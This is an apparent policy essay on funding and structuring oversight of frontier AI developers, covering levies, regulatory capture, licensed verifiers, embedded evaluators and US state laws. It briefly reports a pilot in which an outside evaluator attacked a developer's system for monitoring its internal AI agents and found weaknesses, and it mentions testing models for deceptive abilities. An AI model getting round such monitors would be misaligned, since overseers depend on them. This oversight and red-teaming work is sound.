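Government supervisors can get classified knowledge more easily than private auditors can. DSIT says AISI works with Britain's defence laboratory and can use the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. The United States has such expertise too, but Khan points out that it lacks working arrangements for passing classified information about weapons and cyberattacks to CAISI. Sexton expects private verifiers to have even more trouble getting this information.

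Khan also shows how understaffing can make a legal requirement ineffective. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead, which would at least give developers a reason to want CAISI well staffed.

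Private audits can also increase the total demand for specialists. If each of five developers had three embedded evaluators, each with a team the size of Apollo's, that alone would occupy 90 people, a large share of the few hundred who do such work full-time. Having several evaluators at each developer would make it riskier for any one of them to write a lenient report, but until the field grows, their staff would have to come partly from public bodies such as AISI.

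## Paying for a public supervisor through fees and levies

Congress sets the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation every year, and so far it has funded a few dozen staff. The agencies that examine banks and nuclear plants have thousands of staff and get most of their money from a compulsory levy on the companies they examine.

### How banks and nuclear plants pay

The OCC charges national banks twice a year based on their reported assets and debits their accounts directly. Larger banks pay less per dollar of assets. *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025) sets a surcharge of 50% for banks rated 3 and 100% for those rated 4 or 5, because weak banks take more of the examiners' time. The surcharge applies only to the charge on a bank's first $250 billion of assets. Special examinations and investigations are billed separately at $137 an hour.

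The OCC cost a total of $7.14 for every $100,000 of bank assets in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. At that average rate, a bank with $100 billion in assets would pay about $7 million a year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills nuclear companies by the hour for work on their own plants, such as inspections and licence reviews, and collects most of its remaining costs through annual fees. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) raised the standard hourly rate from $318 to $337. The annual fee for an operating power reactor is $5.55 million, or $5.88 million with the charge for spent fuel, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

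| | OCC | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, fiscal year 2026 | About $1.2 billion (estimate) | $971.5 million (budget) |
| Share paid by regulated companies | About 94%; the rest is mostly interest | About 84%; taxpayers cover most of the rest |
| Who sets the rates? | The Comptroller | The commission, to recover a total that follows from the budget and the law |
| Must Congress approve the spending? | No | Yes, every year |
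| Who can cut the income? | The Comptroller, or Congress by changing the law | Congress, through the budget |

The Comptroller, whom the president appoints, also decides alone how to spend the money. The main formal requirement is to issue a notice of fees by the first business day of December each year (eCFR, *Notice of Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fees and assessments*). In September 2025 the agency cut its general rates by 30% on a bank's first $40 billion of assets and by 22% above that (OCC, 2025). It could afford the cut because it holds reserves of more than $1.7 billion, well over a year's spending.

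Congress controls the total budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A levy of this kind saves taxpayers money, but it doesn't protect the regulator from a hostile legislature, because fees shrink when the budget is cut. The president also has some influence over the fees. The commission recently capped those for certain licensing work to carry out an executive order from May 2025.

### Paying without choosing

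A bank that pays the levy can't choose or replace its examiner, negotiate the price or withhold payment until it has seen the findings. Unlike a client-paid auditor, an individual examiner therefore doesn't risk losing a client by being strict.

The agency as a whole can still lose income if firms are able to switch regulators. Until 2011, an American lender could choose between a bank charter and a savings association charter, and the choice largely determined its federal regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw savings associations and depended on their fees, so it lost income whenever one of them left.

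Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched from the OCC to the OTS in March 2007 by converting its national bank into a savings association. Executives who took part in the talks later told the Washington Post that the OTS had presented itself as the less antagonistic regulator. Within a year, Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

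Washington Mutual, the largest savings association, supplied 12% to 15% of the OTS's income, according to a 2010 report by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC. Senate investigators found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, yet the OTS did little to make the bank fix them until losses were mounting. In an email, the OTS's director called the bank his "largest constituent". The bank collapsed in September 2008, with $307 billion in assets, and is still the largest American bank failure.

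Funding doesn't fully explain the failures of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The agency believed in light regulation, its firms were concentrated in mortgages, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also failed to prevent serious trouble at Citigroup and Wachovia, which it supervised. But Kisin and Manela's study of fees and bank supervision found that American regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid them more, which suggests the problem wasn't limited to the OTS.

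Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and gave most of its work to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It also restricted charter changes by banks under enforcement orders. Banks can still switch to a state charter, and the OCC refunds part of the fee if they switch early enough in the billing period.

An AI supervisor could avoid this by tying the levy to where a developer operates. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, wherever its headquarters are. A developer can escape the charge only by withdrawing from the state, which is much harder than changing a charter.

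### What an AI supervisor would cost each developer

The earlier staffing estimate was about 150 people, at an assumed $350,000 each. The OCC now spends about $435,000 per employee, and at that rate the AI supervisor would cost about $65 million a year. The nuclear hourly rate of $337, multiplied by 1,481 working hours a year, comes to about $499,000 for each person who does inspection or licensing work, including their support staff. The estimate has 115 to 140 people in comparable jobs, which gives a similar total of $57–70 million a year.

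Testing ten major models a year would raise the staff to between 180 and 480 and the cost to between $78 million and $209 million, excluding computing hardware.

Suppose five developers share the $65 million. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, and Meta reported about $201 billion. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue was over $20 billion that year, and Anthropic said its own was about $9 billion at the end of the year. The fifth is a hypothetical newcomer with revenue of $600 million.

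| Developer | Share by revenue | Equal share | Equal share as a percentage of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $41.5 million | $13 million | 0.003% |
| Meta | $20.7 million | $13 million | 0.006% |
| OpenAI | $2.1 million | $13 million | 0.07% |
| Anthropic | $0.9 million | $13 million | 0.15% |
| Newcomer | $0.06 million | $13 million | 2.2% |

The levy is about $1 for every $10,000 of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown fast since 2025, so their shares would now be larger, and including other developers such as xAI would reduce every company's share. With either change, cost would still be a poor argument against supervising these companies. Even if Alphabet and Meta paid nothing, the other three could cover the whole bill with 0.22% of their revenue.

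### Which developers would pay too much?

Total revenue is easy to check, but most of Alphabet's and Meta's comes from advertising. If the levy were based on total revenue, these two companies would pay about 95% of it, regardless of how dangerous their models were. Among smaller developers, it would burden AI laboratories inside big companies that mainly sell something else. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no customers would pay nothing, even if it were training one of the most capable models in the world. Counting only AI revenue would be fairer to the advertising companies, but someone would have to decide how much of a search engine's income comes from AI.

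A charge based on computing power would apply to the well-funded start-up, and it would be heaviest, relative to revenue, for a young company that trains a large model before it has much to sell. If the newcomer used a tenth of the five companies' computing power, it would owe $6.5 million, or about 1.1% of its revenue. Developers also keep their computing figures secret, and the disputes over what to count that troubled SB 1047 would affect how much each company owes.

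Charging by the number of models would burden small developers that publish many specialised versions of their models, including those that give them away. It would also reward companies for registering several systems as one model or leaving internal models unregistered, which would hide the information a supervisor most needs. Nuclear regulators can charge per reactor because reactors are hard to conceal.

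Profit is a poor basis for supervision fees. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, caps each large platform's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so some platforms that reported no profit paid nothing. A young AI developer that spends more on computing than it earns would also pay nothing under such a cap. Meta and TikTok challenged their bills, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled them because the European Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set its method for calculating the fees.

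Hourly fees match the bill to the work, but they may discourage developers from volunteering problems. If three examiners spent two weeks finding out how the team lead in the invented case came to skip the cyber test, the developer would owe about $81,000 at the nuclear rate. That's trivial for the company, but a manager deciding whether to report a problem would know that doing so would lead to a bill. The OCC covers its ordinary examinations with the flat assessment, and an AI supervisor that depends on candour should probably do the same. Dividing the assessment by revenue looks like the least bad option, perhaps with a minimum charge for developers that train very large models.

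### Fee clauses in AI law

New York has already enacted a levy. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the Department of Financial Services will assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the RAISE Act. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. If it pays late, the state may, after a hearing, demand an amount equal to what it owes, which is a weak deterrent by itself. The daily penalty of $1,000 applies to missing or false disclosures.

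The section doesn't define "pro rata", so it could mean equal shares or shares by revenue. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If New York recovered all of that from the same five developers, the newcomer would pay about $2.1 million with equal shares or about $10,000 with shares by revenue. It would count as a large developer because the threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

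The levy won't pay for everything. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, supported by $55 million in donations and capital, will help the state's AI office review developers' safety frameworks. The centre's donors will need the same scrutiny as those behind private evaluators.

The first versions of California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department and let it charge fees to cover its costs. These included a fee when a developer filed a safety certificate, which was in effect partly a charge per model. Legislators removed the division in August 2024, before the governor vetoed the bill. SB 53, which became law in 2025, has no levy.

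### What the payers could object to

In the table, a levy split equally protects the companies already at the top from newcomers, while one split by revenue gives them very little protection. Exempting small companies helps, but under equal shares, a developer whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would cross the exemption threshold and go from paying nothing to paying $13 million.

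The nuclear commission deals with this by lowering some fees and having taxpayers cover the difference. This year it is forgoing $10.4 million from small businesses and $13.7 million from nonprofit educational institutions. Companies that want to license advanced reactors pay $154 an hour for certain work instead of $337, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. An AI levy could treat university laboratories and young developers the same way, though the legislature would then have to appropriate some money every year.

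Dependence on a few payers is a more serious problem. If each company's share of the fees were based on revenue, Alphabet would supply 64% of the AI supervisor's income, over four times the share of the OTS's income that came from Washington Mutual. Alphabet couldn't switch to another regulator, but it could stop building frontier models, and OpenAI's bill would then rise from $2.1 million to $5.7 million. Five companies can also agree on a lobbying position far more easily than the roughly one thousand institutions that pay the OCC. A reserve equal to a year's spending would give the supervisor time to adjust to losing a payer, and a limit on any one company's share would make the loss smaller, but neither would stop the five companies from lobbying together.

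Companies may also pay for supervision they don't get. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the office had made its first full-time hire, little more than three months before its duties begin. Older agencies have a similar problem. The OCC expected to have 21% fewer staff in fiscal 2026 than the year before but to spend only 8% less. At the nuclear commission, the hourly rate rose mainly because overheads were spread over about 121 fewer people. Congress had not cut either agency's income that year, so a levy evidently protects a regulator's income better than its staffing.

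The law could require the supervisor to publish how many examinations it completed and to credit unspent money, beyond a fixed reserve, against the next bill. The nuclear commission has capped its fees for licensing reviews, but capping examination fees would be a mistake if the cap also limited the examiners' hours. A company under examination could answer slowly until the hours ran out, whereas a license applicant wants its review finished.

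## Designs that combine public authority with private examiners

A levy could pay for public employees or for private firms that officials choose and direct. Officials could also license private firms and let developers hire them. Most current proposals for overseeing frontier AI combine public authority with private work in ways like these, and they differ mainly in how they divide the tasks.

### Who should do which part?

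Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three tasks: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. American officials play a large part in all three when they certify aircraft, but a much smaller part when private bodies check radio devices.

Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure from nine such cases. The first step is to judge how critical the audit is, using the four features described earlier, such as the sensitivity of the information and the harm a failure could do to outsiders. Critical audits should go to officials or to auditors whom officials appoint. Efficiency matters more for the others, so the second step is to ask who already has the staff, skill and access, or could acquire them most easily. The last step is to assign each task to a suitable auditor.

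The evidence behind this procedure is rough. For example, Stein and colleagues measured how uncertain an industry's risks are by the length of its international technical standards and the share of them still under development. Because it rests on only nine cases, the procedure is more useful as a checklist than as a finding about what works.

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and nonprofits to carry out the audits, mainly because a purely public system would depend on governments having enough expertise, staff and agility to keep up with the industry. Their "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would sit outside government so that it could change its methods quickly. Auditors would earn accreditation in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities, and could subcontract work they can't do themselves.

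The main disagreement is over the most sensitive model tests, which Stein and colleagues want public bodies to run or help run. Lack of capacity is a weak objection, since Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build a team able to do such tests. Stein and colleagues also expect that public bodies can do more of the work while there are few developers and new models, but will need private help as the number of audits grows. The United States has few enough developers for officials to examine the companies, but testing every model could take hundreds of people.

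Officials and private firms may do better to divide the work by task than by subject. In the invented case, a private firm could establish as well as any official that 39 of the 40 launches had a cyber test, and another firm could check its count. A judgement about how much the missing test matters can't be checked this way, so officials have good reason to make that judgement themselves, even in the governance audits that Stein and colleagues would mostly leave to private firms.

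Four ways of combining public authority and private work have a track record or prominent advocates. A regulator can order a review of one firm and make the firm pay. A government can license private verifiers and require developers to hire one, as the *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 House bill before the U.S. Congress, would do. An industry can fund a body that polices its members under a public agency's supervision, as American brokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Evaluators can also work inside a developer.

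| | Review ordered by a regulator | Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act | Industry body like FINRA | Embedded evaluator today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checker? | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The developer, from licensed organizations | The body assigns its own staff | The developer |
| Who pays? | The firm under review | The developer | Member companies, through fees | The developer, or the evaluator's donors |
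| What may the checker see? | Whatever the regulator's scope covers | Whatever the assessment reasonably requires | For AI, undecided | Whatever the agreement allows |
| What may the checker order? | Nothing; the regulator can act | Nothing; the Commerce Secretary can act | In finance, fines and expulsion | Nothing |
| To whom does the checker answer? | The regulator | The Commerce Department and the developer | Its board and a public agency | The developer, and readers if it may publish |

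### Reviews that a regulator orders

Section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets financial regulators commission a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the reviewer must examine. It can have the firm hire a reviewer that the regulator has nominated or approved, or it can hire one itself, and the firm pays either way. The firm's suppliers and advisers must also help the reviewer. The regulator receives the report and decides what to do about it.

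The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has ordered a few dozen of these reviews in most years since it opened in 2013. A small review may cost tens of thousands of pounds and a large one millions. Because the firm has no control over the scope, there is a greater risk that the work will grow than that the reviewer will be lenient.

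A reviewer in this position wants future work from the regulator, whereas a client-paid auditor wants it from the company. The consulting firm Promontory has worked under both arrangements, and its record suggests that the difference may matter. In a section 166 review that the FCA ordered in 2014, Promontory found widespread mistreatment of small businesses by a unit of the Royal Bank of Scotland. In 2015, New York's financial regulator accused it of softening reports on another British bank, Standard Chartered, which had hired it. Promontory paid $15 million and accepted that some of its work had not met the regulator's requirements. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the result from Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the factories no longer chose them.

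A review can fail even when the regulator approves the reviewer. In 2011 American regulators ordered 14 mortgage companies to hire consultants to look for wrongful foreclosures. The companies chose the consultants, subject to the regulators' approval. By January 2013 the consultants had earned almost $2 billion, and the regulators ended most of the reviews early and settled with the companies instead.

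The Royal Bank of Scotland review also shows how slow and weak this method can be. Promontory delivered its final report in September 2016, more than two years after the FCA ordered it. The FCA declined to publish the full text, so a committee of Parliament published it in 2018. The FCA then concluded that it lacked the power to discipline the bank's managers, because the law left most business lending unregulated.

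For AI, an ordered review would be most useful after an incident. METR and Redwood had only six days to study the Hugging Face attack, on terms they agreed with OpenAI. A regulator with a power like section 166 could have set the questions, kept the reviewers there until they had answers and charged OpenAI for the work. The regulator would need only enough skilled staff to write a good brief and understand the report. But a regulator orders a review when it already suspects something, so it would have no reason to order one in the invented case, where nobody outside the company has heard of the closed ticket.

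### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a limit on some risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must buy regulation from one of them but may choose which. The private regulators work out their own methods and compete for clients. Officials check whether the clients achieve the outcome and withdraw the licence of a private regulator whose clients don't. Competing regulators may find better and cheaper ways of checking than officials would write into rules.

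A private regulator may win clients by being lenient. This happened among New York's emissions garages and English building inspectors, and Countrywide similarly chose a milder public regulator. Hadfield and Clark would address this through licensing, arguing that officials would catch lenient private regulators because their clients' results would be worse.

Officials can judge verifiers by results when they can observe those results often, as with factory emissions. Suppose a lenient verifier has five AI developers as clients, and its leniency triples each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Its clients would still cause a catastrophe only about once every 67 years. Officials can't wait that long, so they would have to judge verifiers by something more frequent, such as missed tests or back-checks, and would need staff who can do those checks.

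Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that legally required audits would create a profession outside the developers and give insurers a trusted basis for covering AI risk. They say technical talent isn't lacking, because evaluators, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise. This is hard to reconcile with a field of a few hundred full-time specialists, though guaranteed demand should eventually attract more. Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes licensed verifiers. Sexton, who is open to either public or private vetting of models, says both depend on a properly funded CAISI.

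### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have CAISI license independent verification organizations, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do the licensing instead.

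The duties grow with the developer's size:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every quarter |
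| Very large | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the verifier judges whether the developer's framework is good enough and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it. The auditor's pay must not depend on its findings, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to read documents on site without taking notes.

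In the hypothetical example, skipping the cyber test would break federal law, because the bill requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per day of violation, so a month of untested use could cost the company about $30 million. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, would have to bring the case. But an auditor who checks once a year might not find the breach until long afterwards, and the company might leave it out of its quarterly report.

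A verifier must send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold an unfavorable one. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate, and the developer must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original assessment. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

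The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. AI supervisors probably need a power like this, which stops short of closing the company, but this one applies only to emergencies, and a skipped test on a small upgrade would not qualify.

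The standard that verifiers apply is a weak point. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a verifier could approve it. Many people who would bear the risk without sharing the profits would reject that tradeoff. The estimate of the benefits would also come mainly from the developer.

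The bill only partly changes a verifier's incentives. The developer chooses and pays the verifier, and nothing in the bill limits how often a developer may switch, although the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest. An applicant must prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, but its income will come from AI companies. The main protections are the threat of losing the licence and the Under Secretary's right to order an extra assessment at any time, including to reproduce an earlier result. This extra assessment resembles a section 166 review and could serve as a back-check. The bill does not specify whether the Under Secretary or the developer would choose the verifier that carries it out.

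Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers. Like the June draft, the bill would shield licensed verifiers from claims over a catastrophe, except claims for deaths or serious injuries caused by the verifiers' wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion because a verifier knowingly passed a dangerous model could not sue the verifier. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, but its section on verification sets no fine for doing so.

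The developers' registration fees would cover only the register, so Congress would have to fund oversight of the verifiers each year. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers. It has six sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the House referred it to committee on 23 July. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, reported that Democrats will take over the main committee in January. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

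### An industry body modelled on FINRA

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a public agency's oversight. Most American brokerage firms that deal with the public must join. FINRA examines them and can fine or expel them, while the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals.

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body of this kind. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

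The industry would fund a body that employs its own testers, so no tester would depend on keeping a client. The developers could still influence the body collectively through its board and budget. To counter this, FINRA gives public representatives more board seats than the industry, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members' interests may shift over time. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. That would be harder for a body with five large members, each supplying a big share of its income.

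Industry funding doesn't fully explain the failures of self-regulation among brokers. Allen Stanford sold $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit, and a 2009 review by FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, found that its own predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 without properly investigating. But the SEC, a public agency, also acted slowly. Its inspector general found that its examiners had suspected Stanford of fraud since 1997, and it did not sue him until 2009.

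Nguyen and colleagues would separate the functions that a FINRA-style body combines. Only money from outside the industry would fund the writing of standards. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Developers would sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to access, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Access to internal models would fix a serious gap in Hassabis's plan, because testing a model in the last 30 days before release would have missed both the Hugging Face attack and the invented team lead's shortcut, which happened earlier.

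American constitutional law also limits what a private body can do alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body can't make such a decision without government review. A private AI standards body that tried to block a release would probably face the same objection, so it would need a public agency able to review its decisions quickly.

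By September the idea seemed to be losing ground. Leicht wrote that many observers expected such a body either never to appear or to have little enforcement power, with members sceptical of safety concerns weakening its standards. He thought it could still work if it appointed outside evaluators to check developers against agreed standards. At the end of that month, the White House signed an accord with developers in which the companies agreed only to meet regularly and develop standards among themselves. The accord did not create a standards body.

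### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, whether or not competitors did the same. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that he called this a key way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. The paper also describes an earlier pilot in March, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

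*Embedded Assessments* recommends that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would control the text, and the developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. Evaluators would take the worst cases to a government body only later, as the practice matures. The assessments would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents and the models' alignment. This minimum does not include checking whether the company follows its own framework, although that is close to the purpose Amodei gave for the whole arrangement.

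Leicht wants the government to secure private evaluators' access to AI developers and use the evaluators both to investigate incidents and to monitor safety practices continuously. He prefers private evaluators partly because agencies are still fighting over who controls AI policy, and expertise built inside the losing agency might go to waste. He also thinks permanent government staff inside private companies would be too intrusive. The evaluators would have no powers of their own but could report directly to officials with the power to act.

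He would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will act in time. His fallback is a request from the White House, which he expects developers to obey because OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public and Meta and xAI value their relations with the administration. He admits that this is an objectionable way to govern. An arrangement based on a phone call is also risky for the evaluators, because the White House could call again and tell a developer to stop cooperating with them.

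Rosenbacke and colleagues object that evaluators inside a company can't stop anything. They also don't consider an evaluator independent if the developer pays it or it answers to the developer, wherever it works. On this view, embedded evaluators are auditors with better access. Leicht responds to part of this, arguing that evaluators are more likely to be captured while developers decide whether to let them in, and can become more adversarial once the government guarantees their place. That is plausible, but guaranteed access doesn't help much if the developer can still choose a friendlier evaluator, so someone else would have to appoint evaluators and control their pay.

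An evaluator's lack of power to stop a developer matters less if an official has that power and the evaluator must report to the official promptly, as under the FRONTIER Act. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that, without such a law, a developer could give an outsider the power by contract. They don't trust powers that nobody has used or tested. A developer could test this one by letting the evaluator shut down an internal system for a day to see whether engineers comply. A contract is weaker than a law, because the developer could decline to renew it after the first costly stop.

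### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 involves the least public authority of any of these schemes. It is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. It says that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

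According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, which would be around the start of February.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since named outside assessors. On 3 December they and the other signatories accepted deadlines of 31 December for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards. CNA reported that each company also promised, by 31 December, to have an internal team that monitors model safety and to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance with the accord.

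The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before agreeing on what the auditors should check them against. An auditor who negotiates its contract in December can't point to a standard that requires it to look at internal launches, so a developer could easily leave them out of the contract. Even if the contract covered internal launches, an auditor who found the invented company's skipped test would report it to the company's board, which could keep the finding private.

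## What American state laws require

The White House accord lets each company decide what its auditor examines, and Congress has passed no law on the subject. The binding American rules written for frontier developers come from California, New York and Illinois. All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but only Illinois requires them to hire an auditor to check that they do.

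The idea of a compulsory yearly audit predates these laws. It was in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Legislators in California and New York included it in new bills in 2025 but later removed it. In 2026, Illinois passed a very similar clause.

### SB 1047: first a supervisor, then only an auditor

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage, and be able to shut a model down completely.

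The first versions of the bill would also have created a small supervisor, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' yearly certifications, advise the Attorney General about violations, and accredit private firms to certify that developers followed its standards. Developers disliked the idea of a new agency with open-ended powers, and Anthropic was among those who asked for changes. In August 2024 legislators removed the division but kept the audit, and had the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration, write the rules for auditors instead.

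From 2026, each covered developer would have had to hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the bill's safety duties. The auditor would have listed any breaches and judged the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff had the authority to enforce the rules. The public would have seen a redacted report, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full one. An auditor that knowingly misrepresented something material would have broken the law.

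OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. After the amendments, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The public debate was mostly about liability and whether a state should act, and the audit requirement got little attention.

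Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Local News Matters' *Newsom's AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models* (2025) attributes the veto to a fear of curtailing innovation, but his veto message focused more on the bill's scope. He wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He made no argument against audits. In March 2025, the expert group he set up after the veto recommended that independent outsiders evaluate advanced models.

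### SB 53 and its missing audit

Wiener's second attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models internally.

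Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public can also report incidents to that office, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

In the summer of 2025, the bill also required large developers to have a yearly independent audit starting in 2030, which would have given an auditing profession more than four years to form. Legislators deleted the clause in early September, about a week before the final votes. The law still requires a framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the company must describe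 its own policy but has no duty to have an audit. A company that rarely used outsiders could apparently comply by saying so.

OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined a similar European or federal scheme. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days after the audit clause was removed. The timing suggests that the clause was dropped partly to win wider support, but the legislature never voted on it separately, so the public record isn't enough to confirm this.

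### How SB 53 works in practice

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study by Ziosi, Singer and others, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. According to its summary, California still has to settle basic implementation questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The study also says the state needs to strengthen the supply of people who can evaluate AI systems. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will need such expertise.

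So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. Officials can compare what a developer sends them with what it publishes, but the law gives them no right to enter the company or ask for a test log. The Attorney General can subpoena documents, as he did after the Hugging Face attack, but he did so months later and alleges that he received little. In 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and investigative technologists, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

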